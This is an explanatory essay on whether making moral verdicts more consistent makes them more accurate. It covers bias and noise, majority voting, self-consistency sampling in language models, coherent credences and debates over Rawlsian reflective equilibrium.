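Some moral verdicts are matters of degree, such as how much Maria owes or how many years an offender should spend in prison. Statisticians often measure the error of such verdicts by averaging their squared distances from the correct verdict. This mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, where noise is the standard deviation, or how far verdicts typically lie from their own average. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman called this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because everyone already accepts that bias is a serious problem and the equation gives noise the same weight.

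Suppose Maria really owes 60 euros, and a judge says 10 euros half the time and 70 the other half. The average verdict is 40 euros, so the bias is 20 euros. Each verdict is 30 euros from the average, so the noise is 30 euros. In units of ten euros, the squared errors are 25 and 1. Their average is 13, which is the squared bias plus the squared noise, 2² + 3². If the judge always said 40 euros, the noise would be gone and the mean squared error would fall to 4. If the judge instead kept the noise but had no bias, saying 30 or 90 euros equally often, the error would fall to 9.

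The equation holds because each error is the sum of the bias and the verdict's deviation from the judge's own average. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and twice their product. The deviations average zero, so the product does too. This is true wherever the correct answer lies, so replacing scattered verdicts with their average reduces the mean squared error of every noisy judge, however biased.

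The gain comes from averaging, and a judge can become consistent without averaging. Suppose the judge instead always repeats its first verdict. Half the time that is 10 euros, with a squared error of 25, and half the time it is 70, with a squared error of 1. The expected squared error is still 13, although the judge has perfect test-retest stability. Developers do something similar when they hold a language model's random choices fixed so that the same input always produces the same output. That alone gives no reason to expect smaller errors.

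Averaging a limited number of verdicts removes only part of the noise. If the verdicts are independent, the average of nine has a ninth of the squared noise of a single verdict, so the judge's error falls from 13 to 5. Averaging more verdicts would bring the error closer to 4 but never below it.

The same distinction applies to people in the 2026 experiment on morally equivalent cases who moved their conflicting ratings closer together. Someone who rated two equivalent cases 2 and 5 on a six-point scale could change both ratings to 3.5, which reduces the total squared error by 4.5 whatever the correct rating is. Changing both ratings to 2 also removes the inconsistency, but if the correct rating is 5, it doubles the total squared error from 9 to 18.

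The guarantee is weaker if error is measured as the distance from the correct amount. Averaging a judge's answers then never increases the average error, but sometimes doesn't reduce it. If the correct amount is 60 euros, a judge who says 20 or 40 equally often is wrong by 30 euros on average, and so is a judge who always says 30.

A noise-free judge has a further advantage if someone can discover the judge's bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein point out in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* that anyone who had seen a team's shots cluster away from the bullseye would expect the next shot to land in the same area. Similarly, if a few cases with known answers showed that a judge always awards 20 euros too little, anyone could correct the rest by adding 20.

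### Verdicts that are yes or no

Nobody can average "pay" and "need not pay" into a verdict that is nearly right. The closest substitute for averaging is to give the verdict the judge reaches most often, but this can make the judge less accurate.

Suppose two judges, Dora and Emil, each hear many cases, with each case framed in many ways. They usually reach the right verdict on some cases and usually reach the wrong one on the rest.

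| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases usually judged rightly | 60% | 70% |
| Right verdicts on those cases | 95% | 80% |
| Right verdicts on the remaining cases | 45% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 65% |
| Verdicts that depart from the judge's usual one | 21% | 23% |
| Accuracy if the judge always gives the usual verdict | 60% | 70% |

Dora's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45, which is 75 per cent. If she became consistent, she would gain 3 percentage points by correcting her occasional errors on the cases she usually gets right, but lose 18 because she would no longer reach any right verdicts on the other cases. Emil would gain 14 points and lose 9, so his accuracy would rise by 5. A researcher who measured only how often their verdicts varied would see almost no difference between Dora and Emil.

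Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, gives the general rule for programs that learn to sort cases into classes. He measures variance as the share of predictions that differ from the program's most frequent one. Each departure adds an error when the most frequent prediction is right, and removes one when it is wrong and there are only two possible answers. Making a yes-or-no judge consistent therefore reduces error only if the departures on cases it usually gets right outnumber those on cases it usually gets wrong.

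Domingos extends the rule to cases where some mistakes are worse than others, which are common in moral judgment. Suppose that Emil's usual verdict is always "blameworthy", and that this is correct in 70 per cent of his cases. He sometimes departs from it, wrongly clearing a blameworthy person in 14 per cent of all cases and rightly clearing an innocent one in 9 per cent. If he always gave his usual verdict, his accuracy would rise from 65 to 70 per cent. But if condemning an innocent person is twice as bad as clearing a guilty one, the 9 points he loses count as 18, more than the 14 he gains, so consistency makes his judgments worse overall.

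A yes-or-no verdict often comes from comparing a graded impression with a cut-off. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, used this to explain why noise can raise or lower accuracy. He studied programs that estimate the probability of "yes" and answer "yes" if the estimate is above one half. Suppose the right verdict is that Maria must pay, and a judge's estimates of the strength of Tom's claim follow a bell curve with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge is right when the estimate is above one half, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to about 2 per cent. If the average is 0.6 instead, halving the standard deviation raises the share of right verdicts from 84 to 98 per cent.

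The size of the bias matters much less than which side of the cut-off the average falls on. If the true strength of Tom's claim is 0.9, a judge whose estimates average 0.6 is badly biased, but would always reach the right verdict without noise. Friedman therefore concluded that low noise can be very important for yes-or-no verdicts even when the underlying estimates are poor.

He illustrated this with a simulated method that works much like a judge who relies on precedent. For each new case, it found the most similar past cases and averaged their answers. As the number of past cases grew from 100 to 12,800, the squared error of its estimates only halved, from 0.165 to 0.083, but the share of wrong verdicts fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. The method pulled every estimate towards the average of all past answers, which did little harm to the verdicts while the two answers were equally common.

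When one answer was three times as common as the other, the same pull moved many estimates across the cut-off. Even with 12,800 past cases, 10.5 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. Friedman reduced this to 1.6 per cent by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate to offset the pull. He could choose the amount because he had designed the problem and knew the answers, and he warned that this is seldom possible in practice. A moral judge who learned from past cases in which most of the accused were guilty could have the same bias, and nobody would have the answers needed to correct it.

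### Taking a majority over a few framings

An operator who wants a judge's usual verdict cannot try every framing, so has to sample a few and take the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 75 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 35.2 and about 25 per cent.

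Independence is hard to achieve among people. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains that voters who never speak to one another still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so one voter's mistake makes mistakes by the others more likely. Holding the shared circumstances fixed in the calculation restores independence, but some possible circumstances will be misleading, and in those the voters are more often wrong than right.

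If an operator asks a language model about the same case repeatedly, starting a new conversation each time and drawing the framings at random, the verdicts on that case are independent. However, the model's chance of being right differs from case to case, as Dora's and Emil's do. A majority vote over three framings raises Dora's accuracy from 75 to 76.6 per cent, because it removes nearly all her rare errors on the cases she usually judges rightly, while her right verdicts on the other cases, though a minority, still often win the vote. Her accuracy falls to 74.7 per cent with eleven framings and about 66 per cent with 101, and it continues falling towards 60 per cent as more are added. Emil's accuracy reaches 71.5 per cent with eleven framings before settling at 70 per cent.

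The encyclopedia entry describes a condition, due to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, under which adding votes never reduces accuracy. For any given amount, the voter's chance of being right must be above one half by that amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Dora fails this test because she has many cases at 45 per cent and none at 55. Emil fails it too, with cases at 30 per cent and none at 70. But if Emil were right 20 per cent of the time on his harder cases, he would pass, because he has more cases at 80 per cent. His accuracy would then rise from 62 towards 70 per cent as votes were added, without ever falling. Even under this condition the majority can be wrong. As votes are added, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which the voter does no better or worse than chance.

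### Why the number of possible answers matters

The case for majority voting in language models comes largely from questions with many possible answers. In a technique called self-consistency, an operator asks a model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, an old Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems.

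Voting can still pick the right answer when a model solves a mathematics problem correctly only 30 per cent of the time, provided its wrong answers are scattered. If seven different wrong answers each appear 10 per cent of the time, the right one is still the most common. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so if the model is right 30 per cent of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the wrong one. Voting's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it would help with verdicts such as "permissible" and "wrong".

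Questions with four options fall between these extremes. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions and compared the accuracy of the most common answer with that of a single answer. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama. Accuracy fell a little on most questions, because a single answer had occasionally been right and the vote removed that chance. On a few questions it rose by as much as 66 or 70 points, which is possible only where the right answer led the vote with a third of the samples or fewer.

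Both models were right on only about a third of the questions, so they had many cases like Dora's difficult ones. More capable models have fewer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, eight times per problem with its reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. On average across the tests, fewer than half the answers were right on 36.9 per cent of the problems without reasoning and 13.6 per cent with it. But reasoning made the wrong answers more alike. On the smaller model's science questions, for example, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 77 per cent of the time with reasoning and 65 per cent without.

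These two changes roughly cancelled out. On 500 mathematics problems, voting among eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for models with and without reasoning. A reasoning model resembles a judge who makes fewer mistakes but repeats them more consistently, so voting can correct few of those that remain.

### Degrees of confidence

A judge may also hold a moral claim with some degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence and write as a number between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. A theorem supports coherence without any assumption about how reliable the judge is.

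For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be, but no set is more accurate than a coherent one in every case. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved this for inaccuracy measured by squared error. James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) used the idea to argue that people ought to have coherent credences because they ought to care about accuracy. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Seiringer and colleagues proved the theorem for proper scoring rules, a broad family of measures under which people expect their best score by reporting the credences they actually hold.

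Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.7 that Maria owes the money and 0.5 that she does not, which add up to 1.2. If she does owe it, the total squared error is 0.3² + 0.5², or 0.34. If she does not, it is 0.7² + 0.5², or 0.74. Subtracting 0.1 from each credence gives the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4, with total squared errors of 0.32 and 0.72. The error falls by 0.02 either way, even though the judge has learned nothing about Maria.

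Only that pair and coherent pairs very close to it, with a first credence between about 0.588 and 0.608, have less error than 0.7 and 0.5 in both cases. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is also coherent, but if Maria owes nothing its error is 1.62, more than twice that of the incoherent judge. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a judge who becomes coherent by adopting other opinions will become more accurate.

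The guaranteed gain is also small unless the incoherence is large. For a claim and its negation, it is half the square of the difference between the two credences' total and 1. Someone certain of both has a total of 2, and so gains 0.5 by moving to a credence of one half in each. The theorem's remedy for a flat contradiction is therefore to suspend judgment, which doesn't require guessing which side is right.

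The same arithmetic covers framing effects. Under one wording, a judge might have a credence of 0.7 that Maria owes the money, and under another, 0.5. The total squared error is then 0.34 if she owes it and 0.74 if she doesn't. Replacing both credences with 0.6 reduces these totals to 0.32 and 0.72. The reduction of 0.02 is the squared noise from the error equation, added up over the two wordings.

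More accurate credences can produce less accurate verdicts. Suppose the two wordings lead to credences of 0.8 and 0.3 that Maria should pay, but she owes nothing. A judge who answers "pay" whenever the credence is above 0.5 gets one verdict wrong and one right. Averaging the credences gives 0.55 under both wordings, which lowers the total squared error from 0.73 to 0.605 but makes both verdicts wrong.

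The argument also depends on the measure of inaccuracy. If inaccuracy is the plain distance from the truth, the pairs (0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) score the same, 0.8 if Maria owes the money and 1.2 if she does not, and no coherent pair does better in both cases. A defender must therefore explain why squared error, or another proper scoring rule, is the right measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several attempts, beginning with Joyce's. It also notes that even opponents can accept the conditional claim that if accuracy is what ultimately makes credences good, then credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

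Williams, in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, finds Joyce's argument a plausible explanation of why consistency is valuable, because it derives that value from the value of true belief. For moral credences, the explanation works only if moral claims are true or false. Someone who thinks moral claims only express attitudes would need another reason to want coherence.

### The inverted judge

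Imagine a judge who answers every yes-or-no moral question correctly, and a second judge who always gives the opposite verdict. If the first judge says "pay" on both Monday and Thursday, the second says "need not pay" on both days. If changing the wording or the order of the accounts doesn't change the first judge's verdict, it doesn't change the second's either. The second judge is therefore as stable and invariant as the first, despite always being wrong.

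The argument also applies to imperfect judges. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time, a second judge who always gives the opposite verdict is right 20 per cent of the time. Both reverse themselves on the same cases, so any score that depends only on how often a judge's verdicts match one another is the same for both. Domingos's definition of variance has this property, because it measures departures from the program's most frequent prediction without using the true answer. A high score for stability or invariance is therefore evidence of accuracy only if there is a separate reason to think the judge is right more often than wrong.

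Coherence is a partial exception, because reversing every verdict can break the logical links between them. Suppose Maria made a firm promise, had a good excuse and owes nothing. A judge who reverses every verdict would say that she made no firm promise, had no good excuse and owes the money. These verdicts contradict the neighbours' rule that she owes it only if she promised. A coherence test would catch this judge, but not one who also adopted a different rule to fit the verdicts.

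### When greater consistency helps

A judge who becomes more consistent by averaging conflicting amounts or credences reduces squared error, even if the judge is badly biased and nobody knows the right answer. Keeping one of several conflicting verdicts instead reduces error only if that verdict tends to be closer to the truth than the ones it replaces.

For yes-or-no verdicts, always giving the judge's usual verdict helps if the judge wavers more, in total, on the cases it usually gets right than on those it usually gets wrong. With several options, the right answer should usually be the judge's most common one, even if it falls short of a majority. Using one standard wording can do better or worse than either giving the usual verdict or letting verdicts vary, depending on how often that wording leads the judge to the right verdict.

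An operator can check these conditions by counting rescues and regressions separately on a sample of cases with known answers. This is straightforward in mathematics but harder in ethics, because the cases with agreed answers may be the ones on which judges seldom waver. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models, for example, were least consistent on disputed cases, and a sample of easy cases gives little indication of whether the usual verdict on a disputed case is right.

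## Why do some philosophers treat coherence as a sign of correctness?

Even when nobody has a list of correct answers, a moral judge can compare verdicts with one another and with general principles, and change whatever does not fit. The American political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known description of this method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and some of its defenders think no other method is defensible.

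Rawls drew on Nelson Goodman, who had asked what justifies the rules of logic. Goodman answered that people change a rule if it yields an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, note that Goodman admitted this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

### How the method works

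The judge first decides which judgments to count. Rawls admitted only considered judgments, which come from people who are able to reach the right decision, have the opportunity to do so, and want to do so. This excludes judgments by anyone who does not know the facts, is frightened or upset, or stands to gain from the result, so Tom and Maria are poor judges of who owes the kennel bill. In a 1951 article, Rawls had also required stability, meaning that competent judges at other times and places had given the same verdict on similar cases. Judgments therefore had to meet a consistency requirement before any principle was considered.

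Rawls also discarded hesitant judgments. Knight objects to this in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006). Suppose one principle matches a person's hesitant judgments on nine cases out of ten, and a rival principle matches only her one confident judgment. If she discards the hesitant judgments, she will favor the rival because it matches the only judgment left. Knight would keep all the judgments and let her decide, during reflection, how much each one counts.

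The judge then looks for principles that explain the remaining judgments and extend to new cases. If Maria must pay, and so must a plumber who skips a booked job for a better-paid one, the principle might be that anyone who breaks a promise for profit must cover the cost. Sooner or later the principle will clash with some judgment, and the judge may change either one. Rawls called the firmest convictions, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, "provisional fixed points", because even these are open to revision. The principles and judgments are in equilibrium once they agree and the judge knows which principles the judgments follow from.

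The equilibrium is narrow if the judge has done little more than find principles that match the initial judgments and smooth out a few irregularities. Rawls asked a judge seeking a wide equilibrium to consider every plausible set of principles and the arguments for each. He doubted that anyone could finish this, and in his book he compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals.

Norman Daniels developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium in 1979 as a method for choosing between moral theories. He held that arguments for and against moral principles come from background theories about persons, society and psychology, among other things. For example, Rawls assumed that persons are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons were less important, which makes it easier to accept utilitarianism,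 the view that people should maximise total well-being.

Daniels also required background theories to have some support of their own. Suppose someone wants to defend the principle that nobody should be very badly off. She reasons that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she believes the claim about responsibility only because she is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, her theory adds no support for the principle.

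Philosophers disagree about how far revision may go. Michael DePaul described a conservative version in which the judge changes a judgment only to remove an incoherence, and always gives up whichever belief was weaker at the outset. He remarked that "perhaps a machine" could do the rest once the initial judgments are in place. DePaul preferred a radical version, in which a person's view may change greatly, as in a moral conversion. Knight agrees, and adds that a film about the lives of people unlike oneself can be a legitimate reason for revision, because it may correct a bias in one's earlier experience.

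### A round of revision

Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a society's distribution of wealth just. She starts out believing that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should tax people and companies to give everyone a good life, and that parents should not determine their children's chances. She also believes that respect for people rules out interfering with their economic choices unless they harm others, that nobody should suffer poverty when there is enough for everyone, and that the present American economic system is unjust.

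Oona first sets aside her conviction about the American system, because it may come from envy or from not understanding how the economy works. She then compares two principles. The utilitarian principle requires society to maximise total well-being, which means taking from the rich and giving to the poor. The other, close to Rawls's own, gives everyone fair and equal access to social advantage and lets them keep what they deserve under rules that do the most for the worst off.

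Both principles explain her convictions about parents and poverty. The utilitarian principle also explains her support for taxation, since she believes that the poor gain more from a transfer than the rich lose. But it conflicts with her convictions about reward and non-interference, because taking away what people have earned may sometimes increase total well-being. These two convictions are easier for her to give up because she believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility, in which case nobody deserves anything. By dropping them, she could make her beliefs coherent.

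The Rawlsian principle would let Oona keep her conviction about reward and most of her conviction about non-interference, but it promises everyone only a good start, not a good life. She can accept that because she sees no reason why hard-working people should pay for surfers' leisure. Determinism is still an obstacle, but she trusts her ethics more because she believes that calm reflection tends to lead towards moral truth, while the truths of metaphysics lie beyond human reason. She then meets the argument that people can be entitled to what they have without deserving it, and replaces "deserve" with "are entitled to" throughout, which removes much of the conflict.

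She finally concludes that hard work entitles people to a reward, that taxes should pay for education and healthcare, and that the state may interfere with economic choices that harm others or create so much inequality that opportunity is no longer fair. She also now accepts that some people may be poor because of their own free choices.

Each step is reasonable, but coherence did not determine which beliefs Oona ended up with. The utilitarian set would also have been coherent, though she would have had to give up two convictions. She chose as she did because she was more confident in ethics than in metaphysics. Someone with the same convictions and the opposite confidence could have become a utilitarian, and if the two principles cannot both be true, at least one of these careful people would be wrong.

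### Evidence, justification or correctness

Philosophers make three different claims about what a person gains by reaching equilibrium. Each of them has a different bearing on accuracy.

Some moral realists, including David Brink and, more tentatively, Daniels, hold that coherence is evidence of moral truth. On this view, a judge whose judgments fit together better is more likely to be right, although the fit does not make the judgments right. This requires some reason to expect coherent beliefs to be more likely to be true than incoherent ones. *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, a master's thesis (Cloos, 2009), cites technical results showing that coherence alone does not provide one. The exact conditions under which coherence indicates truth are a matter for probability theory.

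Other philosophers claim only that coherence helps to justify belief. A person in wide equilibrium may reasonably believe something false, just as a detective who reasons well from planted clues is justified in suspecting the wrong man. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in 1996 that people's beliefs become better justified as they approach a wide equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon is more cautious. He thinks someone can search for equilibrium conscientiously, with good information, and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles.

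This claim is easier to defend, but it says less about accuracy. Someone who wanted right verdicts would have no reason to seek justification if it had no connection with truth. Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that the method may be best understood as a way of conducting moral inquiry, and that it is probably the best feasible way to gain moral understanding and the ability to justify one's convictions to others.

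Constructivists go furthest, holding that the right kind of coherence is what makes a moral claim correct. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (Sayre-McCord, 1985) sketches one such view, on which a principle is correct if it belongs to the best coherent theory that could justify a community's practices. Sayre-McCord imagines an Ideal Theorist with superhuman abilities who works out this theory. Correctness then consists in agreement with the Ideal Theorist, so, as with ideal reflection, a real judge can hold a coherent theory and still be wrong.

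Rawls sometimes claimed less than any of these philosophers. In 1974 he called the method "a kind of psychology", a way of finding out which moral conceptions people hold or would hold after reflection. Kauppinen and Hirvelä observe that most later writers ignored this and treated the method as a way of justifying beliefs.

### Can coherence repair bad starting points?

Suppose a judge hears ten disputes in which someone broke a promise for profit, and orders the promise-breaker to pay in seven of them but not in the other three. The judge finds no relevant difference between the cases, adopts the rule that promise-breakers must pay, and changes the three verdicts to match. If the rule is correct, the share of right verdicts rises from 70 to 100 per cent. If the correct rule is that nobody owes money for breaking a promise, the share falls from 30 per cent to zero. The new verdicts fit the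 judge's rule either way, so the judge cannot tell from that fit whether accuracy rose or fell.

This is the core of what Cloos calls the input objection, that the method cannot produce justified beliefs unless the judgments that go into it already have some credibility. Richard Brandt raised it in 1979. He argued that nobody had given a reason to think a moral claim is more credible when a person believes it more strongly. A perfectly coherent set of moral beliefs could then be a fiction. R. M. Hare and others have added that considered judgments may rest on prejudice.

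Peter Singer gave the objection a scientific basis in 2005. Joshua Greene and colleagues had found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people thought about pushing a man off a footbridge than when they thought about diverting a trolley. Singer explains this by saying that people could kill at close quarters throughout human evolution, but have been able to kill by switching a trolley onto another track for only a century or two, so they inherited an emotional response to the first act and not to the second. He sees no moral importance in how long a way of killing has existed, and concludes that moral theorists should not give judgments based on such responses a central role.

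Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that neither reflection nor expertise made philosophers less susceptible to order and framing effects. If the philosophers in their earlier study did adjust a principle to fit verdicts influenced by the order of the cases, they may have carried an error from the verdicts into the principle.

Defenders of the method can reply that considered judgments have some initial credibility because the filters have removed the most obvious sources of distortion. But a judgment free of known distortions may still be unreliable, and Daniels himself conceded that it would be good to have "a philosophically satisfactory set of credentials" for considered judgments. Cloos tries to supply these credentials by treating some moral intuitions as credible in their own right, though open to revision. This answers the objection only by giving up the idea that all credibility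 comes from coherence.

Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, argues that people's starting moral judgments are probably a mix of true and false ones. Evolution favoured dispositions to cooperate, so if morality has much to do with cooperation, some of the resulting judgments are true. But evolution would also have favoured nepotism and indifference to distant strangers. He also doesn't think people can identify the true judgments by picking those that seem most plausible. A medieval samurai would probably have picked his judgments about honour and might have left out judgments about altruism that were more likely to be right.

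Knight suggests in an encyclopedia entry that the objection works mainly against narrow equilibrium, in which reflection changes little. In a wide equilibrium, a person who accepts Singer's theory can discount the judgments it discredits. Similarly, if the judge of the ten disputes learns that the injured party spoke first in all seven "pay" cases, the judge may decide to trust the other three verdicts instead. Singer complains that a method that can absorb any criticism of itself is close to vacuous. Scanlon replies that the method does rule out deciding in advance that one class of judgments is justified or that another should not be considered.

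Wide equilibrium brings in evidence that doesn't come from the judge's moral opinions, such as findings about order effects, but it can't replace moral judgment altogether. Singer's own argument depends on the claim that the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant. That claim is a moral judgment, and a critic could ask him to justify it too.

A third reply compares ethics with science. Scientists also start from fallible observations and adjust theories and data to each other, and nobody thinks this makes their results worthless. Daniels pointed out that scientists distinguish laws from accidental regularities partly by checking whether they fit with other theories, and he wanted to use background theories to test moral principles in the same way.

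The comparison with a thermometer is weaker than it looks if moral facts have no causal effects, as the realists Hayward criticises believe. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature because the temperature helped cause it, but on this view moral facts never help cause our judgments. Hayward also thinks mathematics is a poor comparison, because false moral beliefs would often have helped people survive, while false beliefs about numbers seldom would have.

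### Kelly and McGrath on unreasonable starting points

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath ask whether reflective equilibrium is an adequate method if moral truths are not of our own making. They set aside the complaint that someone could follow it perfectly and end up with false beliefs, because any method that relies on evidence has this weakness. A scientist with misleading data may reason faultlessly to a false conclusion, and ignoring the data would have been no better.

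Their own objection is that someone could follow the method perfectly and still end up with unreasonable beliefs. They imagine a man whose considered judgments include that killing people at random is morally required. He may be calm, confident, and well informed about the non-moral facts, and have nothing to gain, so the judgment passes Rawls's filters. He then finds principles that fit it and revises whatever conflicts with it. Unlike the scientist, whose misleading data gave her a good reason for her false conclusion, he never had a good reason for his judgment, and arranging his other beliefs around it does not give him one.

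One repair is to admit only starting judgments that the person is already justified in holding. Kelly and McGrath think this avoids the problem, but something other than reflective equilibrium must then explain why those judgments are justified, and most of the important work is done before the method begins. They therefore conclude that reflective equilibrium is not enough.

Most defenders reject the repair because they think people should decide during reflection, with all the relevant theories in view, what counts as justified. In his entry, Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, whose findings are unreasonable even though she apparently follows scientific procedure. People would not blame science for that. But the comparison helps only if she has broken with good procedure by refusing to let evidence count against her belief. The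 random killer could consider every argument, remain convinced, and still have done everything the method requires.

The example is most damaging when the rest of the person's outlook is strange too. Someone who shared most people's judgments about harm, fairness and the value of life would find that almost all of them counted against random killing, and would probably stop endorsing it. Real people with coherent but terrible moral views have usually had more elaborate supporting beliefs.

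### Do different starting points converge?

Rawls accepted that two people, or one person at different times, might reach different equilibria. This matters most for the claim that coherence is evidence of truth, because if there is one moral truth and two people reach conflicting equilibria, at least one of them has been led to a false view. Scanlon recommends that people in this position look for the point where they diverged and ask whose decision there was better. If neither was better, he would call the two views equally justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism.

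The ten disputes show how reflection can both reduce and increase disagreement. Suppose three judges each adopt whichever rule fits most of their verdicts and then change the verdicts that don't fit. The judges who begin with seven and six verdicts of "pay" both end with ten, so they agree on every case, although they may have disagreed on as many as seven at first. The judge who begins with four ends with none. That judge might have differed from the judge with six on only two cases at first, but now differs on all ten.

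Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a richer version as a computer model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). A simulated reasoner starts by accepting a set of sentences, which are logically related to one another and to possible principles. The program then alternates between choosing the theory that best balances fitting the accepted sentences with using few principles, and changing the accepted sentences to fit that theory better, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting set. It stops when neither step changes anything. The penalty makes the simulated reasoner less drastic than the three judges, who would abandon any number of verdicts for the sake of a rule.

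The first simulations showed that the method can be stated precisely without contradiction, and that mutual adjustment can improve features of a reasoner's commitments such as fit and economy. The model has no moral truth to check the resulting commitments against. Andreas Freivogel used the model in *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023) to compare reasoners with different starting commitments. They did not all reach the same commitments, but they agreed more after the process than before it. He concluded that the method can justify several conflicting views, but not just any view.

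The reasoners' increased agreement is some comfort to people who fear that reflection would justify anything. But it is weak evidence that reflection leads to truth, because they would also have agreed more if their shared starting commitments had been false.

### The case against complete theories

In a 1985 article, Sayre-McCord argues against the view that a working moral theory, the kind people use to decide what to do, should be coherent. He defines coherence more strictly than most defenders of reflective equilibrium do. A coherent theory, as he defines it, never gives conflicting directives, links each of its principles to all the others by a chain of justification, and answers every moral question that is legitimate by its own standards. Utilitarianism meets all three conditions, since one principle justifies everything else and settles every case. A theory can be coherent in this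 sense without agreeing with anyone's considered judgments.

He assumes, as most moral theorists do, that the correct theory is coherent, and he adds two premises. First, any theory people actually construct will fall short of the correct one. Second, two different coherent theories about the same subject are always incompatible, because each answers every question, and somewhere their answers or the reasons for them must differ. Any coherent theory people construct is therefore incompatible with the correct theory. He concludes that the coherence of our theories "belies their truth".

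A theory that is merely consistent can avoid this problem because it can leave open the questions its authors cannot answer. Sayre-McCord compares this with physics when there was evidence both that light is a wave and that it is made of particles. Requiring full coherence would have forced physicists to adopt one theory and stick with it, although neither could account for all the evidence. To be consistent, they only needed to limit the claims of both theories until they no longer conflicted.

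Ronald Dworkin defended the stronger demand partly by arguing that it stops people from passing off prejudice or self-interest as intuition. Sayre-McCord replies that a demand for consistent principles does this about as well, and that neither demand stops a clever person from inventing a justification afterwards. He does not object to pursuing coherence as an ideal that may lead to better theories.

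His argument depends on the theories being complete. Two theories that leave many questions open can each be free of contradiction and have principles that support one another, and they may still be compatible with each other and with the truth. Oona's coherence is mostly of this kind, so the argument does not count against it. This is also why Sayre-McCord could argue in 1996, without contradicting himself, that approaching a wide equilibrium makes beliefs better justified.

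Sayre-McCord's argument is a good reason not to treat a theory's completeness as a sign of its truth, but it doesn't show that people with complete theories give less accurate verdicts. Suppose a complete theory answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right, while a cautious one answers only 70, all correctly. The complete theory is false and the cautious one may be true. But a judge who used the cautious theory and had to guess on the other 30 questions would get only about 85 right. A complete theory could also give the right verdict in every actual case and still count as incompatible with the correct theory because it gave the wrong reasons.

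### Conflicts that may be part of the truth

Hayward drops the assumption that the correct theory is coherent. His target is non-naturalist realism, the view that there are moral truths and that they are not part of the natural world of causes and effects. He accepts that two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so removing contradictions removes errors. But he thinks few moral beliefs contradict one another, because most are about reasons, and reasons can conflict without contradiction.

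Maria had a reason to keep her promise to Tom, and if she was short of money, she also had a reason to take the shift. These statements would contradict each other only if we added that there is never any reason to break a promise, which few people believe. Someone who only removes contradictions from her moral beliefs will therefore change few of them and keep most of her errors.

Reflective equilibrium is supposed to do more than this because its users also try to reduce conflict and find simple principles that explain many judgments. Hayward asks why a realist should expect these efforts to bring anyone nearer the truth. If moral facts are independent of human wishes, they may be complicated, include competing demands and not settle every question. For example, favouring one's children may be good and also regrettable from the point of view of justice. A theory that dropped one of these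 judgments would be simpler but might be less true.

A realist may answer that it seems obvious that moral truth must be orderly. Hayward replies that this judgment comes from the same unreliable source as our other moral judgments. Someone who holds many conflicting moral judgments and also believes that moral truth contains no conflicts can restore consistency most simply by giving up that belief. Hayward does not claim that moral truth is disorderly, only that nobody has good grounds for ruling this out.

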